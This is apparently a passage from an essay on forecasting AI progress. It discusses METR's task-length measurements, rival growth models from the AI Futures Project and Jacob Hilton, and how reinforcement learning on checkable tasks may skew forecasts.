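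Rarity also weakens the claim that fewer new skills mean less effort. A model trained on text learns many skills from the same pass through the data, so the amount of data it needs depends mostly on the rarest skill required and only weakly on the number of skills. Suppose each doubling of task length requires a skill half as common in the training data as the last. Each doubling then takes twice as much data, even if it requires only one new skill. The number of skills matters more if the model learns them strictly one after another, as in the Domino model, or if they are prerequisites that later tasks reuse.

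The forum post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* finds the group's conclusion plausible but doubts that evidence from people applies to AI. An employer can learn a lot about a candidate from a week's trial because people who do well for a week usually do well for years. AI systems already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. The post accepts that an AI that could do a week of real work might soon do a year of it, but argues that METR's week-long tasks will probably resemble trials more than real work.

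It also rejects the argument that task length must eventually become infinite because a superintelligence could do tasks of any length. Present methods might not produce a superintelligence. The measure also becomes awkward for very long tasks. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, pointed out that METR counts only the time of people who succeed, so a task that almost nobody can do may still count as short.

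In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton thinks it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. A reply from the AI Futures side mostly agreed about the data but said that the group relied on its conceptual argument instead. Fithian's results also give that argument little support. If longer tasks needed fewer and fewer new skills, difficulty should level off as tasks get longer, but beyond 30 minutes it kept rising with the logarithm of human time. However, METR's tasks at the time took people hours, while the argument concerns tasks that take months or years.

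Hilton also proposed an alternative to Ord's constant failure rate. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include an exceptionally hard one, and the hardest part decides whether the model succeeds. The chance of success on a task of length T is then

1/(1 + T/h)

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. At ten times that length, the model still succeeds 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a constant failure rate. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of h, at the edge of METR's finding that this length is four to six times shorter than h. This is close to the rarity explanation, because a long task gives the model more chances to meet something it has never learned. Retrying or checking would help much less than it does with random slips.

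### Training on chosen tasks

Reinforcement learning changes the forecasts because developers choose the tasks. In ordinary text, a skill's frequency depends on what people wrote. If frequency falls with rank k as k^−1.1, a skill at rank 1,000,000 appears about 160 times less often than one at rank 10,000. A developer who builds enough practice problems for the rarer skill can make up the difference without 160 times more text. Selecting or generating suitable text has a similar effect.

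A model trained this way can improve greatly on the chosen skills while its loss on ordinary text hardly changes, so forecasts based on the loss curve would miss the gain. Forecasts based on task length may make the opposite error and treat the gain as a trend that will continue. The AI Futures Project quotes METR, which thought that training models to act over many steps would probably speed up the growth of task length, but that the gains of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time boost.

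The early gains from scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute, but later ones will take much more, which is a reason for some caution. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises total compute by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Long tasks are also much harder to practise than short ones. As an example, the AI Futures Project notes that playing a billion ten-hour video games takes ten billion hours. A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks gets one success for every two hours of work (measured in human time). If it succeeds 1% of the time on hundred-hour tasks, it gets one for every 10,000 hours. Grading only the final result also gives little information about which steps were wrong, much as a partly correct answer in sparse parity gets no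 credit. Developers can grade intermediate steps, but first they have to know which steps matter.

A program can check code and mathematics, but not whether someone has chosen a good research question. METR's November update found a corresponding gap in models' skills, according to Newsroom America. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lack of practice at tasks that programs can't check may not be the only cause, since judgement may also take more prerequisites than coding does.

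The same gap affects the estimates from Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, argues that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than the forecasts do. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario would suggest. These data are better evidence about real work than any benchmark, but employees may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

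If checkable tasks explain much of the recent progress, forecasts should differ by field. Hilton considers it plausible that for several years around 2030, AI systems will be far better than people at mathematics and other formal subjects but still worse at most office jobs.
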